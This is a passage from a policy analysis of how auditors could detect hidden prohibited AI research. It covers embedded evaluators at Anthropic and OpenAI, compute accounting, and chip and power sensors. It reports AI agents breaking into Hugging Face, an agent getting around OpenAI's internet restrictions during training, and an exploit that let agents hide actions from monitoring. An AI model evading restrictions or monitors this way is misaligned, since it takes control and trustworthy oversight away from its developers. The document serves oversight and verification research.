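In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. This exercise was closer to what a search for prohibited work would require because METR examined whole companies, including their unreleased models.

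The companies could not veto the final report, but they could remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a participant approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave without the public finding out. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or that had little to do with its central question. It attributes some of its choices to the need for good working relationships, and says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

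Letting developers leave silently would be a serious flaw in enforcing a ban. A developer with an unlisted team could take part until an auditor asked an awkward question, then withdraw, and outsiders could not tell it from a company that had never joined. The developer would also be the one to identify its most capable model. If a covert team had trained a better one, METR would have had to find out some other way.

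Anthropic had more control over a review that METR published in May. The company had argued, based largely on a survey of 16 employees, that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not automate research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was in progress, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared.

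The underlying survey material was more informative than Anthropic's summary of it. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. But METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five.

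Lorica reports that from August to October 2026, in its later study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR reviewed staffing figures, employee surveys and the computing used for training, and interviewed about 15 people. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Staffing figures that included names and assignments could help an auditor find an unlisted team, but METR used its figures to explain the pace of research.

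A developer can make cross-checking harder by giving auditors different model names from the ones it uses internally. In that study, Anthropic told METR about several unreleased models under codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3, which METR understood to be different from the names used inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's explanation. Such codenames protect trade secrets, but an auditor looking for unreported work would need the internal names to match a model with its budget, access list and staff.

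According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. An inspectorate would face the same conflict between making its work checkable and keeping a company's methods secret. It could report to governments in confidence, but companies most want to keep their methods from rival governments.

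### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and admitted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

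METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- The second tier comes with more information, and evaluators can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
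- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If METR objects to a redaction, it can say so without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better for outside readers than those of the May review. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

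The six evaluators would have a better chance than METR's earlier reviewers of coming across an unlisted team, because they can see internal systems directly and get to know employees over lunch. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks of a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). An engineer who had heard about an odd project could mention it without making a formal accusation.

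But managers who hid a project from their own risk team would hide it from METR by the same means, because METR's access is equivalent to that team's. Finding the project would take records from the personnel, finance and security departments, which a risk team has little reason to use.

The exclusions could also cover some of the most useful evidence under a ban. Legal privilege would usually protect a memorandum on whether the ban applies to a project. Auditors might need details of model architecture to tell whether a new training method was prohibited. Anthropic has understandable reasons for both exclusions in a voluntary safety review. A treaty could narrow the exclusions, for example by requiring a log that lists the date, author and general subject of each privileged document without revealing the advice. Courts in the United States already use such logs.

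### Objections to embedded evaluation

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests.

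Krell is probably right about a general audit of everything the company does. A narrower search would need fewer people, because auditors could compare complete lists, investigate the mismatches and use software to go through documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for, but he does not explain how six people would handle the workload. Krell also prefers the arrangement to having none, but he treats it as a pilot and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

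Funding looks like less of a problem. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and free use of their models. METR therefore has no fees to lose if it upsets a company, but it could lose access, and its own account of the four-company exercise shows that this risk affected its decisions. A commenter on that account argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

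The companies also choose who evaluates them. A developer could pick a friendly evaluator, or an honest one with no experience of searching for concealed work. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is a good sign of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But outsiders still can't know from this which evaluators Anthropic would choose if it had a secret to protect, so under a ban the verifier should appoint the evaluators.

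### Whether employees can talk to auditors

Auditors who lack complete records depend on employees willing to tell them what is missing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had allowed the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of that incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

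Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned the remaining employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with these organisations.

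OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

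OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusation, and outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The dispute could still discourage employees from speaking to investigators, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. If three people whose work involved outside investigators could misjudge what they were allowed to share, an engineer with a suspicion about a neighbouring project would have good reason to keep quiet. A treaty or law would have to state plainly what employees may tell an inspector and forbid employers to punish them for sharing it.

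The November agreement was part of a programme with four organisations that OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes these assignments and reports that the assessors can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and internal documents as their work requires.

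In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

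The approval list would work poorly for finding a hidden team. An employee who knew about the team would probably not be on the list, and the assessor would have to tell the company hiding the team before approaching that employee. OpenAI designed the programme to assess the safety of known models, and the list interferes less with that work.

Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, describes these terms. It praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The right to report a refusal is valuable because, under a ban, repeated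 refusals to confirm what a group of engineers was working on would give the verifier a reason to demand a wider search.

### What the law can compel

All these arrangements are voluntary, so the developer can renegotiate or end them. Some authorities have the legal power to demand access, though mostly for purposes other than finding hidden research.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A team with a prohibited training method and no released product would therefore be largely beyond these powers,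 even if the AI Office knew about it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. It does not require an outside audit. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company. This list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told METR about a hidden project probably could not rely on that protection.

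California can also sue, and it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 in which OpenAI lost control of its systems. In a civil case, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents and make employees testify under oath. The state's lawyers could learn about an unlisted team this way, including from people the company would never have put forward for an interview. But a lawsuit has to start from a specific allegation and can take years.

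Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much they could reveal about unlisted teams will depend on whether auditors test that the developer has shown them everything. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own safety procedures could pass every declared project without examining any undeclared ones.

### Levels of assurance

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a scale for comparing audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much auditors can see and how far they have to trust the developer. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as most outside evaluators have done so far. At the fourth, they verify continuously and use methods meant to withstand deliberate deception. AVERI describes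 this level as suitable for international treaties.

METR's reviews up to May 2026 were near the lower end of this scale because METR relied heavily on material the companies selected. The embedded team at Anthropic ranks higher because it has continuing access and can look for things itself. But it works there by invitation and with exclusions set by Anthropic, so if it reported no hidden projects, that would be little evidence that a company determined to deceive it had none.

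At the company with 2,000 employees, auditors at the highest level would choose their own interviewees and take staff, access and spending records directly from the systems that produce them. They would have a good chance of finding 40 people with their own managers and cluster. But two engineers who kept their notes on paper and held real jobs in a permitted project would appear in those records as ordinary employees. Unless one of them talked, the auditors would have to catch them when they ran an experiment.

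## Whether computing records reveal unreported work

An auditor who knows how many chips a company has can look for chip time that the declared projects don't account for. Managers can rename a team and approve its work without a written record, but the team's experiments still use chip time. At a company where every research group wants more chips, that time has to come from another project.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes an early case for governing AI through computing power, which it calls "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". "Excludable" means that suppliers can refuse chips to particular users. Advisers writing in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) add that only a few companies have enough computing power to matter. They acknowledge that the approach is contested because some countries already restrict exports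 of the hardware.

### Chip-hours as a balance sheet

For any reporting period, the basic calculation is

unexplained computing = total capacity − idle capacity − declared uses

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, which could supply 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If 7% of the chips are idle and declared projects used 300 million hours, about 12.5 million hours remain, equivalent to 37,000 chips running continuously. Some of these hours will have an ordinary explanation, such as jobs that crashed before they wrote a log entry, but the auditor has to find out whether all of them do.

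A developer could do prohibited work and still show a remainder of zero. It could leave chips out of the total, report busy chips as idle, or record prohibited experiments under a permitted project. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known data centres as a separate task from finding hidden ones and from checking that declared work is lawful. The subtraction helps only with known data centres, so it would miss a secret state facility.

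Developers probably have most of the raw data on their computing use. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies are likely to track computing meticulously to control costs, and a pretraining run takes months of planning and requires reserving dedicated hardware. The reservation also gives an inspector evidence that someone approved the run. Sorting the hours by purpose is harder. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that AI companies "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need". It cites Anthropic, which plans its computing as a single pool rather than by workload. Both papers could be right, because the software that assigns jobs to chips may record every hour without anyone recording what the job was for.

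If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has a second set of records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which providers compile allocation logs, billing records and usage figures for each customer. The audits are meant to enforce limits that the United States might place on how much computing certain customers may rent. An inspector could compare the provider's totals with the developer's own. The provider's records show how much computing a customer used, but not what it was for.

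### Dean and Larsen's method

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a developer could keep computing records that outsiders can audit. They want to verify a slowdown in which companies move chips from research on more capable AI to serving customers. In their two example disclosures, this research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. An inspector enforcing a ban could use the same records, although they did not design the method to find a secret project.

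The company first logs every workload with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Identity | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| Customers' use of models | Account key or login | Model, amount of text, usually the transcript | Whether the results feed into training |
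| The company's own use of models | Account key | Model, amount of text, usually the transcript | Whether the results feed into training, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, amount of text, usually the transcript | The workloads under observation |

The transcript is missing where the company has agreed not to retain the data.

An inspector could use such a log to work out part of the organisation's structure. The owners' names point to a team, and the code may include its specialised tools. The links between jobs become more useful as agents do more of the research, since one engineer can start an agent that launches forty other jobs. But no field records who authorised the work, so a verifier looking for approvals would have to add a field for them.

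Next, the company converts the computing from its different chips into a common unit and sorts the workloads into capabilities work and everything else, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Work counts as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, the generation or filtering of data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of models for these purposes. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely. The company also estimates how much of its computing is idle, counting spare chips, out-of-service chips and new racks not yet in use.

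In their example of a company that has not slowed down, the result is:

- 64% for capabilities research and development
- 19% for serving customers, and another 2% for customer use that later feeds into training
- 4% for classifiers that check for misuse
- 4% for other research and development
- 7% idle

The company then publishes the figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to appear. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies more thoroughly if a false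 figure could get them into trouble. Executives could still lie, and staff could conspire without their knowledge. People could also shift work into a convenient category without lying outright.

Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. For example, a company could use computing outside its own accounts or label capabilities work as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The estimate rests on argument, and only trial audits at real developers could show whether it is realistic.

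If a ban covered only one line of capabilities research, the company that gave up scattered-site training could do the prohibited experiments, correctly classify them as capabilities research and publish accurate totals. Nothing in the disclosure would look wrong, because other capabilities research would still be legal. To find the experiments, an inspector would have to examine individual projects within the largest category, which the published sample leaves out.

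### What fits inside a 6% error

If the 6% is a share of all computing, up to 60,000 of the developer's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents could be doing unreported work. If it is a share of only the 64% used for capabilities research, the figure is 38,400. About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s, which is 0.0008% of this developer's capacity. Auditors would have to reduce a 6% error by a factor of 7,500 to detect an experiment of that size.

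The margin is also large enough to hide much larger projects. 60,000 H100s could train DeepSeek-V3 in about two days, if DeepSeek's reported figure is correct and its chips were roughly equal to H100s. They could repeat the larger Llama 3.1 run in about three weeks. So the accounts cannot rule out that the developer secretly trained a model comparable to the best open models of 2024.

Auditors could use the published totals to rule out a project that held 200,000 chips for three months, and a new model at the 2026 frontier may need computing on that scale. Shorter runs are harder to exclude. Half a million chips running for one day would use 12 million chip-hours, or 3.6% of the two-week total. Auditors should therefore check the log day by day rather than rely on the published totals.

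A 6% error would leave a large developer more room to hide work than a small one. At a developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would cover 600 chips, which is plenty for research on methods but too few to train a frontier model.

Sampling gives auditors a better chance of finding small projects. Suppose the covert team runs its experiments under a false description in the "other research" category, which has 40,000 of the million chips. If the auditor draws 30 projects in proportion to their computing, a project with 1,000 chips has about a 53% chance of appearing in any one disclosure. For a project with eight chips, the chance is 0.6%, rising to about 14% over a year of fortnightly samples. If auditors sampled the capabilities category this way, an eight-chip project there would have about a 1% chance over the year. After drawing the right project, the auditor would still have to read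 the code closely enough to see that the description was false.

### Instruments on and around the chips

All these records come from the developer's own software. Chip-hours are also a crude measure because they record how long a job held a chip, not how much calculation the chip did. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of hardware that could give verifiers an independent measurement.

The first uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and confidential computing protects data while the chip is processing it. Verifiers could build on these features so that chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis. This approach might eventually have the smallest margin of error of the three. Some versions are already common because they improve cybersecurity, but they are not ready for use between rival states. A verifier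 would need to trust the chip's supplier, engineers still have to solve several technical problems, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a cluster so that its operator can show that no undeclared workload ran there. The paper does not cover how to decide which workloads are lawful or how to find hidden clusters.

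Rival governments may not find a chip that both trust to analyse this traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, proposes avoiding this problem with analogue components that both sides can inspect, repeated calculations and physical monitoring. The system would disclose only what the parties had agreed on. A related forum post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, calls for tests to identify the typical causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure to investigate them. It cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence. Taps are at the design stage, and Baker and colleagues list suitable devices and reliable ways to analyse the traffic as unsolved problems.

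Sensors that measure electricity are further along, at least in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a Rogowski coil, which measures the current in a cable from outside, on the supply to a graphics processor. The coil recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running a finished one. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted activities, idling and running finished models, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared work, after a median of three seconds.

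The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, sensors on the example developer's 70,000 idle chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour, although chips that really are idle might cause fewer. Inspectors would therefore have to look for repeated alarms from the same machines.

Kimpson treated all training as prohibited, so his test does not show that a sensor could distinguish scattered-site training from lawful training. The sensor would suit a simpler rule that banned all training. The plan in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which governments might enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run finished models. Any training would then be a violation, so auditors would not have to judge its purpose.

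Power readings are much weaker evidence against an operator who can choose the best possible disguise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out. In the worst case, their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41% of that capacity.

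The fraction fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work at an observed operating point. For the developer with a million H100-equivalents, that would still be 59,000 H100-equivalents. The 0.059 figure is close to Dean and Larsen's 6% only by coincidence, because the two figures describe different errors. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone constrain hidden computing only weakly. To rerun the work, the verifier would also need a secure cluster and a developer willing to hand over the code and data.

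### Methods that no declared research explains

Inspectors who miss small-scale research may still discover it when someone uses the result, so Scher wants them to review training code on monitored clusters. If the two engineers' company tried scattered-site training on a declared cluster, a reviewer might notice an unfamiliar method of combining updates from distant machines. If the method matched no published paper and no research the company had registered, the reviewer could ask who developed it, when, and on which chips.

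A new method usually comes after failed versions and small tests. If the company says an employee had the idea last month, inspectors can look for those tests in the computing log. But not finding them would not prove the company had hidden anything. Some new methods take almost no computing to test, as Barnett found, and an employee might have brought the idea from another company or got it from an AI system. Inspectors would need a second source, such as an interview with the engineers, before making an accusation.

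MIRI's draft agreement includes a list of approved methods, so using an unapproved method in a mid-sized training run would be a violation wherever the method came from. Under a treaty without such a list, inspectors would have to show that prohibited research had taken place.

Inspectors could begin reviewing code without new hardware if a treaty gave them access, but they have no shared list of methods to compare it with. Companies keep their methods secret, so one that looks new to an inspector may have been routine inside the company for years. Each developer would therefore have to register its existing methods in confidence when the ban began. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran, perhaps by repeating part of the training on a secure cluster. The review can't reveal research that nobody uses, or that someone uses only on unmonitored chips.

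### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's pause is a useful test of these ideas because the company said specifically what its chips would not be doing. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences with further simulated attacks.

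The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outsider relying only on the September statement could have believed for another three weeks that training was still paused.

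Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI's statement did not name the models it covered or explain how broadly the company defined tool use, so even someone who learned of a training run might not have known whether it broke the pause. Electricity use would not have shown whether OpenAI kept to the pause, because it could have moved the chips to smaller models or to customers. Neither newspaper reports outside confirmation of the dates.

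METR and Redwood Research published findings about OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, but these came from a pilot review earlier in the year and did not verify the pause. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI broke its word, and it probably had records that could have supported its account. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had paused some uses of its frontier models in research clusters and then "worked through each workload individually" to decide what could safely resume. To do this, it must have had some way of identifying the workloads.

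To check the September pause, an auditor would have needed a list of the covered models, fixed at the start and using their internal names. The auditor could then have compared it with:

- the start and stop times of every training, evaluation and inference job for those models
- the dates of checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training
- logs of the models' use of tools
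- total chip-hours in each cluster, to see where the freed chips went
- the orders to stop and resume work, with the names of the people who gave them

Dean and Larsen's log would cover some of this, but it records the model only for inference and monitoring, so the company would have to add it to training entries too. Fortnightly totals would not be enough either, because an 11-day pause could fall across two reporting periods that both include days of normal training.

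Auditors would need to take particular care with the tool logs. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood, in their pilot, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If agents could still do this during a pause, the logs could be incomplete even if management was honest, so an auditor would have to compare them with network traffic and chip use. The outside assessors OpenAI announced in November could help check a future pause, but for the September pause they would depend on whatever records OpenAI had kept.

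## Telling prohibited preparation from permitted work

Suppose auditors at the 2,000-person company find twelve engineers who appear in no staff directory and have a cluster to themselves. The twelve may be working on scattered-site training. Or they may be building a product that the company wants to keep from competitors, or testing models for a dangerous ability and keeping the test questions secret so that nobody trains on them. The auditors' level of concern should depend largely on how often honest companies have teams like this.

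### What an indicator is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that comparison. To update a suspicion, an auditor multiplies the odds of a violation by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 5% of developers are violating a ban, and 90% of violators have a secret team, compared with 30% of compliant developers. In a group of 200 developers, nine of the 10 violators would have a secret team, but so would 57 of the 190 compliant developers. Although violators are three times as likely to have a secret team, a developer with one would have only about a 14% chance of being a violator. A regulator who accused all 66 developers with secret teams would be wrong about 57 of them.

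The main problem is that 30% of compliant developers also have a secret team. Even if every violator had one, the probability of a violation would reach only 15%. If 1% of compliant developers had one, the likelihood ratio would be 90 and the probability 83%. An indicator that most violators lack can also be strong evidence if it is rare enough among compliant developers. One that appears at 20% of violators and 0.5% of compliant developers has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises the probability to 68%.

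Nobody can measure these percentages for a ban that does not exist yet, and the starting figure is also a guess. If only 1% of developers were cheating, a ratio of 90 would raise the probability that a given developer is cheating to 48%. Analysts who disagree about how many developers cheat may still agree on the ratio, so they can at least discuss how much a piece of evidence should change that probability.

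Several weak indicators can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Three independent indicators with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise the probability of prohibited preparation from 5% to 59%. But missing directory entries, a reserved cluster and a locked code repository are not independent, because a secret product team at an honest company would explain all three. Once auditors find one of them, the other two are likely even if the company is honest, so finding them adds little evidence.

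### Teams, tools and approvals

The things verifiers can see most easily tend to be common among honest developers, as the table illustrates with invented figures. The percentages are the chance that a verifier finds each item, so they are low for things that are easy to hide. The last column starts from a 5% probability of a violation.

| What the verifier finds | At violators | At compliant developers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation |
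|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large cluster | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| Training code for many scattered sites | 40% | 8% | 5 | 21% |
| A secret team of specialists in the banned technique | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| A written approval for the banned work | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 84% |

A large cluster and general training software are almost no evidence of a prohibited purpose, because every serious developer has them. Code for scattered sites is more specific evidence, but engineers also write it to cope with unreliable networks. A secret team of specialists is harder to explain, but a company might hire the same people to improve its own data centres and keep quiet about it for commercial reasons.

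A signed order to start the banned work has very few innocent explanations. But a violator may keep only one copy or give the order aloud, and with these figures, verifiers who searched only for approvals would miss nine violators in ten.

A single document is also easier to fake than a cluster of evidence. In the early 2000s a foreign intelligence service told the United States that Niger planned to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. A confirmed sale would have been better evidence of a weapons programme than any purchase of machine tools. But the documents behind the report were forgeries, and US agencies eventually withdrew the report. If one in 50 compliant AI developers were targeted by a convincing forgery, the likelihood ratio for a written approval would fall from 100 to below 5, and the probability of a violation would fall from 84% to about 20%.

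### Work that looks the same from outside

Scher describes high-risk organisations as those relatively likely to do banned research, for instance because their legitimate work resembles it. The developers that inspectors watch most closely would therefore also produce many of the false alarms.

A team that measures whether models can automate AI research has much the same staff and tools as one trying to build that ability, and may even train a model to do the prohibited task. Scher expects tests of this ability to include fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can bring out skills an ordinary test would miss. Verifiers would thus be about as likely to find a test suite or a fine-tuned copy of a model at either team, which gives such evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1.

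What the team does afterwards is more informative. An evaluator has little reason to keep improving the copy once the measurement is finished, while a builder would carry on, write thousands of new practice tasks and use them in the next full training run, where auditors could look for them. But a violator could use an evaluation team as cover, so auditors can't clear a company just because its evaluators are doing real evaluations.

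Defensive and offensive cyber research overlap even more. Both sides search software for flaws, and defenders often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Both sides also use some of the same products. Companies buy a program called Cobalt Strike to simulate attacks on their own networks, and criminals have used pirated copies in real attacks.

Under a ban on offensive hacking research, inspectors could ask what a team did with the flaws it found. A defensive team should have sent reports to the software makers, who should have records of receiving them. A team that had found hundreds of flaws over a year and reported none would have trouble showing that its work was defensive. An offensive team could still report the flaws it didn't need, so a large number of reports would be only moderate evidence that a team's work was permitted.

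The same experiment can be both safety research and capabilities research. Teaching a model to catch its own mistakes, for example, makes it safer to rely on and better at long tasks. Because Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capabilities research, a company using their method would gain nothing by stressing the safety benefits. They think the exact definition of capabilities research matters little, as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work that falls outside it.

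That definition is reasonable for a slowdown, in which companies may continue some capabilities research and auditors check how much. Under an outright ban, it would outlaw a lot of safety research. Governments could exempt safety research, but then violators would want to call their work safety research, and auditors would have to judge how much each project improved capabilities.

### How the wording of a ban changes the evidence

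If a treaty bans training a model to automate AI research, inspectors have to find out why a team trained it. If the treaty bans all training above a certain size without permission, they only have to show that such training took place. The remaining innocent explanations would be a faulty measurement or a mislabelled job, so evidence of training would have a much higher likelihood ratio for a violation than under the first rule.

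Software that classifies what chips are doing could help enforce a ban on all new training, but Scher thinks most realistic bans would be harder to enforce this way. Improvements to training data are difficult to define, so he suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated material, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers. Inspectors could check these limits without judging anyone's motives, but they would still need a reliable way to confirm which data the developer had used.

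Broad wording also covers harmless work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Scher cites this as the closest precedent for multilateral controls on a category of software. Security researchers objected that the wording could cover tools and information they exchanged to fix flaws, and in 2017 the group added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. The exemptions protected legitimate work, but they also allowed an exporter with bad intentions to claim an exempt purpose.

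Advance registration makes an unlisted team stronger evidence of banned research without widening the ban. If developers must register every project near the limit of the ban, honest ones have good reason to comply. Inspectors might then find an unregistered team at 60% of the developers doing banned research and at 2% of the others, where somebody had forgotten or misread the rules. The ratio of these two rates would be 30, and finding an unregistered team would put the probability of banned research at 61%.

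Scher calls evading the registration process a flagrant violation in itself, so inspectors could act before they knew what the team was working on. The penalty should still depend on what they then find. If forgetting a form carried the same punishment as secret research, nervous developers would register every trivial project, and reviewers would have less time for the important ones.

### What analysts saw in Iraq in 2002

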